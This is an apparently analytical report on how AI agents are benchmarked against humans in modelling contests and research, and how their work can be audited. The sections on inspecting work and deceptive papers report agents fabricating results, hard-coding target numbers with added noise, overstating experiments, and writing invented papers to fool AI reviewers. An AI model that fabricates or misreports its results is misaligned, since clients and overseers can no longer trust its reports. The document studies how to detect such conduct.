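On the tennis problem, the paper that Wu and colleagues chose as their reference is the only one of the 11 that does not answer "yes". An agent that gave the same answer as the reference paper would therefore score 9.1%, while one that guessed "yes" without looking at the data would score 90.9%.

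The researchers recognise that such a score does not measure modelling quality and say they exclude the problem from their headline ranking, but the published averages include it. Without it, GPT-6 Astra would average 66.2% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 62.8%, and the gap between them would shrink from 4.8 points to 3.5. More than a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's lead over DeepSeek comes from a single run whose answer apparently matched the majority's.

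Another problem required teams to recommend a plan for managing tourism in Juneau, Alaska. It has the opposite weakness, because very different answers get the same score.

| | Reference paper | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily limit on visitors | 11,000 | 20,000 | 16,000 | 14,000 |
| Fee per visitor | $55 | $20 | $30 | $30 |
| Visitors per year | 1.49 million | 1.45 million | 1.43 million | 1.73 million |
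| Sustainability score | 1.007 | 0.900 | 0.706 | 79.1 |

Fable's sustainability score looks wildly wrong because it is on a scale from 0 to 100. Fable stated this scale, and the answer file did not specify one. Dividing by 100 gives 0.791, which is between the other two agents' scores. The comparison would still mean little, because each team or agent defines sustainability differently, and 0.8 on one index need not be better than 0.7 on another. Wu and colleagues conclude that the file should specify the scale. Yet one of their seven zeros was for a Juneau answer with invalid units, which is a harsh penalty if the instructions did not say which units to use.

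The plans are also hard to compare value by value. GPT-5.5's plan would admit almost twice as many people a day as the reference paper's, but its expected total for the year is slightly lower. Whether its daily limit is too high depends on the length of the season, the fee and how crowded the city can be on its busiest days.

All three agents scored 42.9% on this problem, and so did GPT-6 Astra. Plans this different are very unlikely to be equally close to the winners' plans. An agent would get this score, three-sevenths, if it earned full credit against three of seven papers and none against the other four. Whatever the cause, the score does not distinguish a limit of 14,000 visitors from one of 20,000, a difference that would matter a great deal to a city.

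### Profits above the maximum

Agents lose nothing by beating the reference, but this rule works only if the improvement is real. In the crop-planting problem, agents plan what a village should grow over seven years, and the reference is the optimum that Wu and colleagues calculated themselves. For the version where the village sells surplus crops at half price, they calculated a maximum profit of 58.7 million yuan. GPT-5.5 reported 66.5 million and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reported 70.4 million.

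No valid plan can earn 13% or 20% more than the true maximum of the same problem, so the agents must have broken a constraint, miscalculated the profit or solved a different version of the problem. The last is quite possible. The researchers' maximum uses a limit on demand for each plot taken from the winning paper, and an agent could reasonably have read the official statement differently. This maximum is below both agents' profits, although the researchers comment that it falls between them. It does so only in the other version of the problem, where surplus crops go to waste.

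A scorer that counts higher profit as better would give full credit in all of these cases. When the reference is a calculated optimum, a higher profit should trigger a check instead. The agent could include its planting plan in the file, and a program could add up the profit and test each constraint. It is more believable that an agent would beat a reference from a student paper, but the same check would show whether it had found a better plan or only reported a higher profit.

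### What a winning paper would score

Without a score for the winning papers themselves, readers cannot turn GPT-6 Astra's 64.58% into a share of the human level. Wu and colleagues could calculate that score from values they already have. For a problem with *n* papers, the average human score would be

*H* = (1/*n*) Σₚ [1/(*n* − 1)] Σ_{q≠p} *R*(*p*, *S*_q)

The program would compare each paper with all the others and average the results. The agents' scores would need no adjustment, because leaving out each paper in turn and averaging gives an agent the same score. The calculation needs at least two papers that give the same value, so problems with only one such paper would have to be excluded from both averages.

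The dragon-dance problem illustrates what scoring the winning papers against each other might show. Suppose a third of the papers sampled whole seconds and so got the wrong answer, and that a right answer and a wrong one score 49.82% against each other, whichever is the reference. The human average would be 67% with three papers and would approach 78% with a very large number. The agents' 83.4% would then be better than the average winner's score, although it looks like a deficit of 16.6 points.

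For answers that either match or do not, the human average depends only on how the papers divide. If groups of *n*₁, *n*₂ and so on give the same answer,

*H* = Σ *n*ₖ(*n*ₖ − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)]

This gives the 82% mentioned earlier for the tennis problem. Seven papers whose answers split into groups of three, two and two would average only 10/42, or 24%, while an agent that agreed with the largest group would score 43%. An agent could therefore have a low score and still agree with the winners more often than they agree with one another. Nobody has calculated whether the MCM papers divide like this, so GPT-6 Astra's 46.2% on those problems could be above or below the human level.

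An agent that scores above the winners' average is not necessarily better at modelling. It can score well by always choosing the most conventional answer, while a team with a correct but unusual approach will score badly. The measure is most useful where an independent calculation can establish which answer is right, as it can for a given dragon path.

### Right numbers from wrong models

Wu and colleagues ask agents to include their modelling decisions and any uncertainty analysis in the answer file, but only the main numbers for the final question count towards the score. An agent can therefore get full marks without defending any of its assumptions. Contest judges look for that defence, so a high score here does not predict a high award.

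A correct number does not prove that the model is correct either. *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* (2026), a study of repairing mistakes in optimisation models written by AI, found four models that did not match the problem but still produced the right answer. This can happen when the mistake concerns a limit that does not affect the best solution for that particular dataset.

Suppose a factory has room to store 50 crates, but an agent's model allows 500 by mistake. If the best plan for this month stores only 30 crates, the model will give the right plan and cost, and every check on those numbers will pass. If the factory uses the same model next month, when demand is higher, the plan may call for storing 80 crates, more than the factory has room for.

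## Inspecting the work behind the report

An auditor who opened the agent's program would soon find the storage limit of 500 crates, but someone who has only the report may never notice it because the plan and its cost look right.

Suppose an agent reports that it fitted a regression to every match in the tennis data and found no effect of recent form. A reader can look up the references, but cannot tell whether the agent fitted that regression, whether it used all the matches, whether the program finished, or whether the program produced the published coefficient.

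Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much a research agent's logs and code help an auditor find faults in its paper. They studied two agents, The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory, which Liu and colleagues had adapted as a baseline for MM-Agent. Both sometimes made up their own data or used only part of the data supplied, without saying so in the paper. Both also tended to report the experiments that had done best on the test data. A language model that audited the papers alone was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. When it also had the logs and code, it was right 74% of the time. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) gives later figures for this work of 53.7% and 81.5%.

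### 117 papers under three kinds of review

The fullest comparison of papers with the files behind them comes from computer science. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a simple framework called ResearchArena and gave three agents 13 topics, from compilers to computer vision. Each agent worked on each topic three times, choosing a question, running experiments and writing a paper. This produced 117 papers at about $9 each.

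The researchers evaluated every paper in three ways. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an automatic system, read only the manuscript. All three agents then reviewed each paper with read-only access to its workspace, which held the code, logs and result files. Finally, two of the researchers inspected the paper and files together to check integrity, but did not give a score.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
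|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | K2.5 |
| Score from the manuscript (0–10) | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Score with the workspace open (0–10) | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Paper and files disagree | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Fake or incorrect references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Underpowered experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Plan and execution disagree | 18% | 21% | 33% |

The Stanford reviewer gave Claude Code's manuscripts 5.45, close to its scores for human researchers' papers. It gave an average of 5.59 to 100 papers accepted by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and 5.34 to 100 that ICLR rejected. Those averages are only 0.25 points apart, whereas the conference's human reviewers scored the two groups 1.52 points apart. The 5.45 is therefore little help in telling which group Claude Code's manuscripts resemble.

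The Stanford reviewer also gave papers from FARS, another automated research system, an average score of 5.06. *FARS* (2026) reports a much lower average human rating of 3.17 for 140 of the system's papers, although the two sets of papers differ and the scales may too.

All three agents scored lower once reviewers could open the workspace, but the reviewers had also changed, so the drop may not be due to what they found there. Kimi Code, the most lenient of the three reviewers, gave averages of 6.2 to Claude Code's papers, 5.7 to Codex's and 5.0 to its own, all higher than the manuscript scores. Codex, the strictest, gave 2.9, 3.9 and 1.9, in the same order. If Kimi Code had been the only reviewer, opening the workspace would have appeared to raise the scores. To isolate the effect, the same reviewers would have to score each paper with and without the files.

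Reviewers with access to the files can also miss or forgive mismatches between the files and the paper. In one paper on compilers, Claude Code claimed to have tested 87 benchmark programs, but its files supported only 20. The reviewers' instructions made such a mismatch grounds for rejection, yet the reviewers gave the paper an average score of 5.33, above Claude Code's overall score of 4.60.

The human inspection is better evidence because people can check objectively whether a number in a paper matches the result file. Zhang and colleagues found three types of failure. They call the first "fabricated results", but it ranges from invented numbers to a setting in the text that differs from the one in the code. In one of the worst cases, Kimi Code wrote target results into a program and generated its "measurements" by adding random variation to them. The second type is underpowered experiments,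 such as a test on one small dataset where readers would expect several. The third is a mismatch between plan and execution, such as a planned comparison with another method that the agent never runs.

Based on the percentages, paper and files disagreed in two of Codex's 39 papers, 12 of Claude Code's and 30 of Kimi Code's. The difference may be partly due to how much each agent attempted. Kimi Code planned 13 experiments per paper but spent only about four hours on the whole project, while Codex planned about six and spent almost seven hours. Codex had fewer gaps to cover, but even when it reported its work accurately, it often produced small pilot studies that could not support a broad conclusion.

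The researchers judged that none of the 117 papers reached the standard of a top venue. The highest average score with the workspace open was 6.0, on a scale where 6 means "marginal, needs revision" and 8 means "accept". The researchers did not inspect the files behind any human papers, so there is no human rate to compare with the 5%, 31% and 77%. The results also come from models from early 2026, and Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) write in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that a limitation measured on one model is evidence about that model on that date.

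### Where modelling reports fall short

Agents' contest reports have a similar weakness. In the postgraduate-contest study, Liu, Huang and colleagues found that models scored steadily lower as the work moved from identifying and formulating the problem to code and validation, where they typically got only 2 to 3 out of 10.

To find out why, the researchers took every subtask that scored below 8 at a given stage and had a language model group the graders' comments into causes. The table lists the most common causes, with the range across four models. A subtask can have several causes.

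| Stage | Commonest causes of low scores |
|---|---|
| Assumptions | Not checked (67–74%); necessary conditions missing (56–65%) |
| Model construction | Incomplete structure (46–81%); unclear variables or symbols (32–61%) |
| Solving | No result to check (36–59%); key steps missing (26–45%); solution not verified (24–53%) |
| Code | Results not reproducible (72–76%); no usable code (58–89%) |
| Analysis of results | No validation or comparison (54–62%); no meaningful results (44–80%) |

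Most of these are omissions. Graders blamed unrealistic assumptions in at most 1.3% of low-scoring cases and an unsuitable solution method in fewer than 3%. Liu, Huang and colleagues conclude that the models have reasonable ideas but carry them out badly. That may be right, but the grading method favours this result, because graders could easily spot a missing step but needed knowledge of the subject to spot a wrong assumption.

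The researchers also argue that early mistakes spread because agents don't go back to correct them. Their evidence is that faults in early and late stages occur together. A stronger test would be to correct an agent's assumptions by hand and see whether its later stages improve.

Among Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones were better at understanding the problem but little better at the later stages of solving, coding and analysing results. The other models in the study were Qwen3-235B, two versions of DeepSeek-V3.2 and o4-mini. Much stronger models have appeared since. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both average more than 80% on the CUMCM problems in TB-MathModel, where an agent must compute numbers to score at all.

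Some of the weakness may also come from MM-Agent's framework, which every model used. If the framework often left programs out of the final report, even a much larger model would get low marks for code, and it would look as if scaling had failed. The framework cannot explain everything, because 89% of o4-mini's low-scoring subtasks lacked usable code, compared with 58% of DeepSeek-V3.2-Instruct's. Running the same models in a general-purpose harness and grading the reports by the same criteria would show how much the framework matters.

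### A missing program and a failed one

An agent may score zero for code because it never wrote a program, because its program crashed, or because it ran one successfully but left it out of the report. A client can't check the numbers in any of these cases, but the differences matter when judging the agent's ability. An instruction to attach the code would fix only the third problem.

Liu, Huang and colleagues define "no code" and "cannot be executed" as separate causes. However, their detailed figures for the code stage have no column for the second, so the published results do not show how often programs failed to run. They also report mismatches between code and model in under 1% of low-scoring cases, but a grader can hardly find a mismatch when there is no code to compare.

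Under the same criteria, an Outstanding MCM paper could also score zero for code, because COMAP tells student teams not to send their programs.

### Papers written to deceive

*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) also tested what reviewers can see, by giving them deliberately unsound papers. GPT-5 wrote machine-learning papers without running any experiments. It invented the data and used tactics such as claiming extraordinary gains, comparing against weak methods or hiding a gap in a proof. Three models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) then reviewed the papers from the text alone.

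The researchers used 200 real ICLR submissions to set the score that counted as acceptance. A threshold of 7 out of 10 came closest to matching the conference's own acceptance rate of 32%. At that threshold, the AI reviewers accepted between 32% and 67% of the invented papers, depending on the tactic, so even the least successful tactic did about as well as a typical real submission. At a slightly lower threshold, which corresponded to at least an even chance of acceptance by people, the rates were 49% to 82%. These rates cover only the AI reviewers' decisions, and no conference accepted the papers.

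Reviewers sometimes flagged a paper for suspected fraud and accepted it anyway. Depending on the tactic, o3 gave an accepting score to between 26% and 52% of the papers it had flagged. The researchers then explicitly asked reviewers to look for fabrication, using 50 real and 50 invented papers. The share of papers with at least one warning rose from 57% to 86%, but acceptance also rose, from 28% to 44%. o3 reached at most 67% accuracy in telling real papers from invented ones, and every other combination of model and method scored between 45% and 57%. When o3's only task was detection, it flagged 98% of the invented papers but also 84% of the real ones.

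Newer models are better at finding errors, at least when the text contains a clue. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) inserted 357 errors into copies of 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from a changed decimal to a citation that reversed the original finding. Given a one-sentence request for a review, GPT-5.5 found 61% of the errors in astrophysics and 64% in machine learning, while Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12% and 11%. The Stanford reviewer from ResearchArena, tested only on astrophysics, found 41%. Most systems raised few false alarms on the unaltered papers.

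Running code helped when the reviewer had instructions to check the work in detail. With those instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 found 79% of numerical errors and 55% of mathematical errors in astrophysics from the text alone, and 91% and 71% when it could also use tools. With tools but only the one-sentence request, it wrote no scripts and found 42% and 19%.

These results don't show that newer reviewers would catch the *BadScientist* papers. A changed decimal usually contradicts another number in the paper, but an agent that invents a whole experiment can make all its numbers agree, so an auditor needs the files to expose the fabrication.

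### An audit in four steps

An auditor can work through a modelling report in four steps. The effort estimates below are rough and assume a contest report whose code and data are available.

| Step | What it catches | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the code | Crashes, missing data, results that change between runs | Stored answers, a wrong model | The original computing time, plus an hour to set up |
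| Trace each number | Invented, miscopied or misattributed results | A correct copy of a wrong result | About three minutes per number |
| Perturb the assumptions | Fragile conclusions, coarse approximations, hidden limits | Faults that the chosen changes do not affect | One run per change, plus an hour or two to choose them |
| Test on held-out data | Overfitting, selection of lucky results | Problems that the new data share with the old | One extra run, plus finding or setting aside data |

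Reproducing a result by rerunning the code does not prove that the code computed it, because a program that prints a stored answer would give the same output. ReAgent, the system in *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), therefore reads the code before running it. It looks for hard-coded results, parts of the method that never run, and data that differ from the paper's description. It then runs the experiments and compares the output with the paper.

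Missing files are often a bigger obstacle than dishonest code. Shen and colleagues could not audit 92 of 188 sets of files from research agents, in 79 cases because the data or a trained model was unavailable. They rightly count these as unverifiable rather than inconsistent. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found that 83% of research-agent systems release code but only 38% release seeds and traces. A seed fixes a program's random choices, so without it even honest work may give slightly different numbers when rerun.

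An agent can make the rerun much easier by preparing for it. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) required an agent to keep a record it could only add to, and to provide one command that regenerates every reported number, table and figure. A reviewer built on a different company's model used these records to recompute the results in the first drafts of all five papers in the study. It found problems of interpretation, which the agent then fixed. Five papers are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that a rerun can be part of the normal workflow.

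The second step is to trace each number to the run that produced it. Finding the same value somewhere in the files isn't enough. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied a benchmark in which only 21 of 135 agent submissions had passed an integrity check. They labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 submissions by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. A simple search for the value would have accepted 87–95% of these misattributed numbers.

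The researchers' own checker also uses the words around a number to decide which result the number should match. Of the 85 claims it certified, people judged 78 to be traceable. But it certified only 23% of the claims it examined, and most of the claims it didn't certify were traceable too. An auditor should therefore check uncertified numbers by hand before calling any of them false.

For a report with 60 important numbers, that would leave about 46 to check by hand, which would take 2.3 hours at three minutes each. Checking a random sample takes less time. If a tenth of the numbers are wrong, a sample of 20 has about an 88% chance of including at least one wrong number (1 − 0.9²⁰). The auditor should also check every number the main recommendation depends on.

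Changing the assumptions catches errors that the first two steps miss. Rerunning the faulty dragon-dance solution would presumably have reproduced its wrong speed, but a smaller time step would have revealed the missed peak. Raising demand in the factory example would expose the wrong storage limit. The auditor has to choose changes that matter to the decision, which takes more skill than rerunning a program.

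The fourth step is to test the model on data the agent has not used. Suppose an agent tries 20 versions of the momentum index and reports the one that best predicts the next point. If momentum does not exist and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one version passes a 5% significance test is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Testing the chosen version on new matches brings the chance of a false finding back to 5%. If the agent claims its model works elsewhere, the new matches should come from another tournament.

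Luo and colleagues checked whether an agent had looked at the test answers by flipping 20% or 30% of the labels at random. A method that didn't use the answers could not be expected to score above about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would suggest that the agent had seen them. They found no such cases.

Many contest problems require a design rather than a prediction. An auditor could test the mirror field design under weather conditions the agent did not use.

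Together, the four steps could take a specialist most of a day for one report, and the workload grows with the number of reports. Gusev and Bernal Neira let groups of agents work on theoretical research for a few weeks and estimated that they would need months to review all the output. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked. Automatic checks can reduce the work, but somebody still has to decide whether the assumptions suit the client's problem.

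### Auditing the students too

Human-written papers need the same audit, because reviewers often cannot rerun the code behind them. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on making AI research easier to verify, code is available for only 40–50% of published papers, depending on the venue. Reading the code also takes reviewers a lot of work.

Serious errors can therefore go unnoticed in work by professional scientists. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a paper whose authors claimed to have sampled a signal 800 times a second. An AI reviewer opened their code and found a delay that limited sampling to about twice a second. The expert assessing the review said that a human reviewer would not have opened the code, and that the error, if real, undermined the paper's core data. References also need checking. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses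 100 fabricated citations that reviewers at NeurIPS missed in 2025.

If researchers audit only the agents, the students will look more careful because nobody checked their work. For past contests, the students' files may no longer exist, so an auditor would have to rebuild the model from the paper. The fairest method would be to rebuild the agents' models from their reports too, without using their files. Auditors should expect errors on both sides, since recalculation has already exposed mistakes in winning papers on the dragon dance and crop planting.

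In a future study, researchers could ask both students and agents for their code, their data, a log of their work and one command that regenerates the results. Auditors could then check each submission without knowing whether students or agents had produced it.

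## Comparisons with matched conditions or real outcomes

Auditing old contest papers cannot make the original comparison fair, because the winning papers are public, the students and agents worked under different conditions, and the researchers chose both the rubric and the judge. Other designs avoid some of these problems by using new questions, giving people and agents the same task and time limit, or checking whose predictions come true.

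### Two Finalist teams

MM-Agent helped two undergraduate teams become Finalists in the 2025 MCM/ICM, which Liu and colleagues describe as the top 2.0% of 27,456 teams. The problems were new, so the agent had no winning paper to copy. COMAP's judges chose the Finalists, whereas GPT-4o marked the MM-Bench reports against a rubric the researchers wrote.

However, the award went to students who used MM-Agent, which Liu and colleagues call a "modeling copilot". The students could discard its weak ideas, correct its code and rewrite its summary. The result is evidence that a team with MM-Agent can do very well, but a strong team might have become a Finalist without it.

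How impressive two Finalists are depends on how many teams used the agent. If *n* teams did, and each had a chance *p* of becoming a Finalist without its help, the chance of seeing at least two Finalists anyway is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ − *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹

| Teams using the agent | If each had a 2% chance anyway | If each had a 10% chance anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04% | 1% |
| 10 | 1.6% | 26% |
| 20 | 6% | 61% |
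| 50 | 26% | 97% |

Luck would be a poor explanation for two Finalists if only two teams used MM-Agent, but the same result would be unremarkable if 20 well-prepared teams used it. Twenty is a realistic number, since BNBU alone entered 190 teams that year.

The other entrants are also a poor control group, because many were probably less well prepared than the assisted teams and some presumably used language models too. A better test would recruit teams before the contest and give a random half of them MM-Agent and the rest an ordinary chatbot. It would need about 1,100 teams in each group to detect a rise in the Finalist rate from 2% to 4%, or about 360 in each to detect a rise from 32% to 42% in the share with an Honorable Mention or better.

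### What the contests allow

An agent cannot enter the MCM or ICM alone, because COMAP's *MCM/ICM Contest Rules, Registration and Instructions* requires a team of one to three students. The 2026 rules permit AI tools if the team declares them, but the team must check that anything a tool produces is accurate, including citations, and does not copy someone else's text.

COMAP's October 2025 policy requires teams to declare AI tools, including mathematics software, translation software, coding assistants and auto-complete (COMAP, 2025). In its examples, teams that use a chatbot report the exact wording of the query and the complete output, while a team that used AI only for translation need only say so. COMAP warns that it will act on papers that teams probably prepared with undeclared tools. The next contest runs from 28 January to 1 February 2027, and COMAP says it has made several changes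 to its policy since last year, so the 2026 rules may not apply in full.

The organising committee of China's postgraduate contest set somewhat different rules for 2025. Teams may use AI to find information, develop ideas, analyse, program and write, but not to replace their own thinking and core innovations. The final text must be in the team's own words. A team that cannot confirm the source of a formula it took from an AI tool may say so, but the judges may give no credit for the formula. They give none for a formula that has no derivation, citation or identifiable source.

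Declarations of AI use could help researchers learn how students use AI. But comparing the awards of teams that did and did not declare it would give weak evidence of its effect, because a team's strength might influence how much it uses AI, and some teams might use it without declaring it.

Separate human-only and with-AI divisions would make human results easier to interpret, because they would provide a baseline without AI assistance. AtCoder, a Japanese company that runs programming contests, is considering such divisions for its longer optimisation contests, according to its *Planned Changes to the Generative AI Rules for AHC* (2026). It has already banned generative AI from its short optimisation contests, with a few exceptions such as translating the problem. AtCoder's *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* explains that AI had made it harder for participants' own reasoning to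 affect the results, and that people who paid for more expensive plans could gain an advantage. Comparing the two divisions would not be a randomised experiment, because participants would choose which to enter.

### Questions from unpublished papers

Researchers can also avoid leaked solutions by using questions that people have answered in unpublished work. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human teams had submitted to NeurIPS. One question was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for.

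An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 spent six days on each question, with web access, a $3,000 budget for model use, and credits for renting graphics processors. It could not see the human team's paper. An author of each human paper then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for a leading conference, on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). Both papers were clear rejections, with the one on personas scoring 2 and the one on tables scoring 1.

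The agents did almost all the engineering without help. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Their literature reviews impressed the reviewers, who found the agents' first hypotheses similar to the human teams' early ideas. The agents were worse at testing these ideas. They used small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, quickly dropped their more ambitious ideas, and presented weak negative results as important findings. On the question about personas, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours.

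An AI reviewer within the system rejected every draft over about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded mainly by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. They also gave too much weight to the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, the manuscript-only system discussed in the previous section, which had recommended accepting early drafts. Yet Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented results in the final papers. In five cases a helper agent invented or misreported a result, and the main agent caught the error each time.

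These are good reasons to think that the agents handled open-ended research badly, but the comparison with people is incomplete. The human teams spent months on their work and used far more computing power for training. Nobody scored their papers on the form used for the agents' papers. Each reviewer also knew that an AI had written the paper, and each had already chosen a different way to answer the question. Reviewers can reject human papers too, and when NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

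More time might not have changed the outcome, since both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, even after a 24-hour extension. The researchers reran the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. This agent spent the whole $3,000 model budget in just over two days. It found a more realistic dataset, but its experiments were still too small and it made no new contribution.

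The same model can do much better in another system. ScientistTwo, a Google research pipeline, also uses Opus 4.8 for coding and experiments. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that the pipeline improved on the published method in 86 of 107 machine-learning problems. Nine human reviewers read 33 of its papers and rated them about as highly as accepted human papers. Most of this evidence comes from the system's developers. The tasks also had datasets and programs that scored each attempt, so the agent could tell whether a change had helped. Modelling contests rarely provide such a program, and none could determine whether Juneau would be better off with a limit of 14,000 visitors a day or 20,000.

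*Into the Unknown* (2026) gives agents a research direction from the original paper's author, which makes it easier to attribute a weak result to poor execution rather than a poor idea. A modelling study could similarly give an agent a prize-winning team's plan and assess how well the agent carries it out.

### The same task and the same clock

PaperBench, a benchmark from early 2025, had people and agents try to reproduce the results of published machine-learning papers from scratch. The original authors helped write the grading rubrics. On a set of papers that both groups attempted, the best agent scored 27% and the human baseline was 41%. Because people and agents attempted exactly the same task, this comparison avoids a difficulty with using old contest papers. But reproducing a paper is less open-ended than solving a modelling problem, because the paper already gives the question and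 the method.

RE-Bench, from the independent evaluator METR, also controls the time limit. It has seven problems in machine-learning research, each with an automatic score. Agents from 2024 and 2025 did better than human experts when both had little time, but worse when both had longer. A study with only one time limit would have missed this reversal. The same could happen in a modelling contest, so researchers should compare agents and students after, say, two hours, one day and four days.

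Human teams and agents given the same number of hours can still have unequal resources. In ten hours, three students can do at most 30 hours of work, while a company can run hundreds of agents at once. A spending limit may therefore matter more for agents than a time limit. Researchers should state the limits they set and whether those limits include the cost of failed attempts.

Gusev and Bernal Neira found no later results for PaperBench or RE-Bench, so these human leads don't show how current agents compare with people. Scores on related tests have risen sharply. On the hardest tasks in CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce published results using the original code and data, the top score rose from 21% in 2024 to 78% for a model released in late 2025. Kirgis and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment in which agents beat the human baseline at speeding up the training of a small language model.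 Agents may therefore have overtaken people on tasks with a clear score while still doing badly on open-ended ones.

Researchers can keep old human scores useful by rerunning only the agents. Deep Origin's *when last year became ancient history* describes such a rerun of the company's DO Challenge. In 2025, 20 human teams competed, all with the same ten-hour limit. For the 2026 rerun, the company used newer models for its agent's software engineer and reviewer roles and kept the tools and the rest of the set-up the same, so any change in the score is more likely to come from the models. The human scores remain valid as long as the task and rules stay the same, but each rerun increases the risk that solutions have entered the models' training data.

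### Which version an expert prefers

An expert can compare two pieces of work and choose the better one instead of giving marks. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026) used this method for 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. The tasks come from professionals with an average of 14 years' experience and produce real work products, such as documents, spreadsheets and presentations. According to Epoch AI, an expert in the field sees the task and two unlabelled results, one from a model and one from a human professional, and ranks them, which gives the model a win, a tie or a loss.

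This avoids two weaknesses of the modelling benchmarks. The researchers do not have to decide how many points structure or innovation is worth, and the human standard comes from experienced professionals rather than students.

When GDPval appeared in 2025, experts preferred the best model's work or called it a tie in 47.6% of comparisons. By December 2025, the top rate had risen to 70.9% (Arora, 2025, *GDPVAL*). Arora calls this a win rate, but it probably includes ties, as the earlier figure does. This matters because a model with 50% wins, 20% ties and 30% losses would have a rate of 70% with ties included and 50% without them.

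More recent rankings do not update that comparison with people. Claude Opus 5.5 leads Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1* with 1,866 points, followed by Muse Wonder Full with 1,857. These are Elo ratings, which compare models with one another, so they do not show whether Opus 5.5 is better or worse than a professional. On the usual Elo scale, a nine-point lead means that Opus 5.5 would win about 51% of direct comparisons with Muse Wonder Full.

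Results also depend heavily on the choice of tasks. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of projects on which an AI's work is at least as good as a human's. The best rate was 2.5% at the index's release and has since reached 15.8%, with Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. This is far below GDPval's 70.9%, even though Fable 5 is newer than any model available in December 2025. Much of the gap may be because GDPval's tasks are well specified. A modelling contest shares features with both benchmarks, because the problem statement lists what to deliver but the team decides how to represent the problem.

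For modelling, an expert could read an agent's report and a student paper and say which one a client should rely on. The researchers would have to put both in the same format, because a 34-page report from an agent would be easy to tell from a student paper within the 25-page limit. Even then, the expert might prefer a report with invented data or a hidden coding error, so they would also need to see the files, as in the workspace audits described earlier.

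### Waiting for the outcome

Some models can be tested against real outcomes. One of the 2026 MCM problems asked teams to predict how long a smartphone's battery would last under different kinds of use. Researchers could run several phones until they shut down and compare the times with each model's predictions. A persuasive summary would not affect this comparison. COMAP reports that 8,574 teams chose this problem, so there would be many human predictions to compare with if teams submitted models in a form that others could run.

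MLE-bench comes close to this design. Its agents enter 75 past machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle, and a program compares their results with the human leaderboards. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that the best score rose from 17% in October 2024 to 64% in February 2026. But people have discussed these competitions online, so a model may have learned solutions in training. Predicting future events removes that risk.

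Epidemiology is well suited to testing forecasts against real outcomes, because health agencies regularly publish new counts of cases and hospital admissions. An agent and a team of epidemiologists could each submit a forecasting model before the next counts appear. Both would have to use only the data available at a shared cutoff date, since agencies often revise recent figures. They should also give a range of likely values, because a forecast of 500 admissions is more useful if hospitals know whether 900 is plausible.

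The tennis problem can show how much data such a test may need. For a prediction with two possible outcomes, a common measure is the Brier score:

*B* = (1/*N*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

Here *p*ᵢ is the predicted chance that the server wins point *i*, *y*ᵢ is 1 if the server wins it and 0 otherwise, and *N* is the number of points. Lower scores are better. If servers win 65% of points, predicting 65% every time gives an expected score of 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275.

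If momentum is real and moves the server's chance of winning a point between 60% and 70%, with each value equally common, a model that always knows the right value has an expected score of 0.2250. That is only 0.0025 better than always predicting 65%. An 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level would require about 2,800 independent points, or roughly a dozen long matches. On a single match, the constant prediction could easily score better than the model that knows the right value.

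Outcome scoring is also hard to use for advice. Juneau can adopt only one tourism plan, so nobody can observe what would have happened under another. For the 2026 problem about supplying a Moon colony, the outcome is decades away at best. A model can also predict an outcome well without showing what causes it, which would not satisfy a client who wants to know what to change.

### What each design can support

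The table compares the designs. Its last column gives the strongest claim each design can support if researchers carry it out well.

| Design | Weakness it removes | Cost | Realism | Objectivity | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official judging of assisted teams | Leaked solutions; the researchers' own rubric and judge | $100 entry fee per team, but hundreds of teams for a controlled test | High | Medium, because experts judge the paper but do not run the code | The agent helps student teams win higher awards |
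| Unpublished research question | Leaked solutions | In the six-day study, up to $3,000 per run for model use, plus computing and expert review | High | Low to medium, because reviewers know who did the work | The agent's work did or did not meet an expert's standard on this question |
| Same task and clock | Different tasks and time limits | Experts' time for every task | Medium, because the task usually needs a clear target | High if a program scores it | The agent does better than these people in this amount of time |
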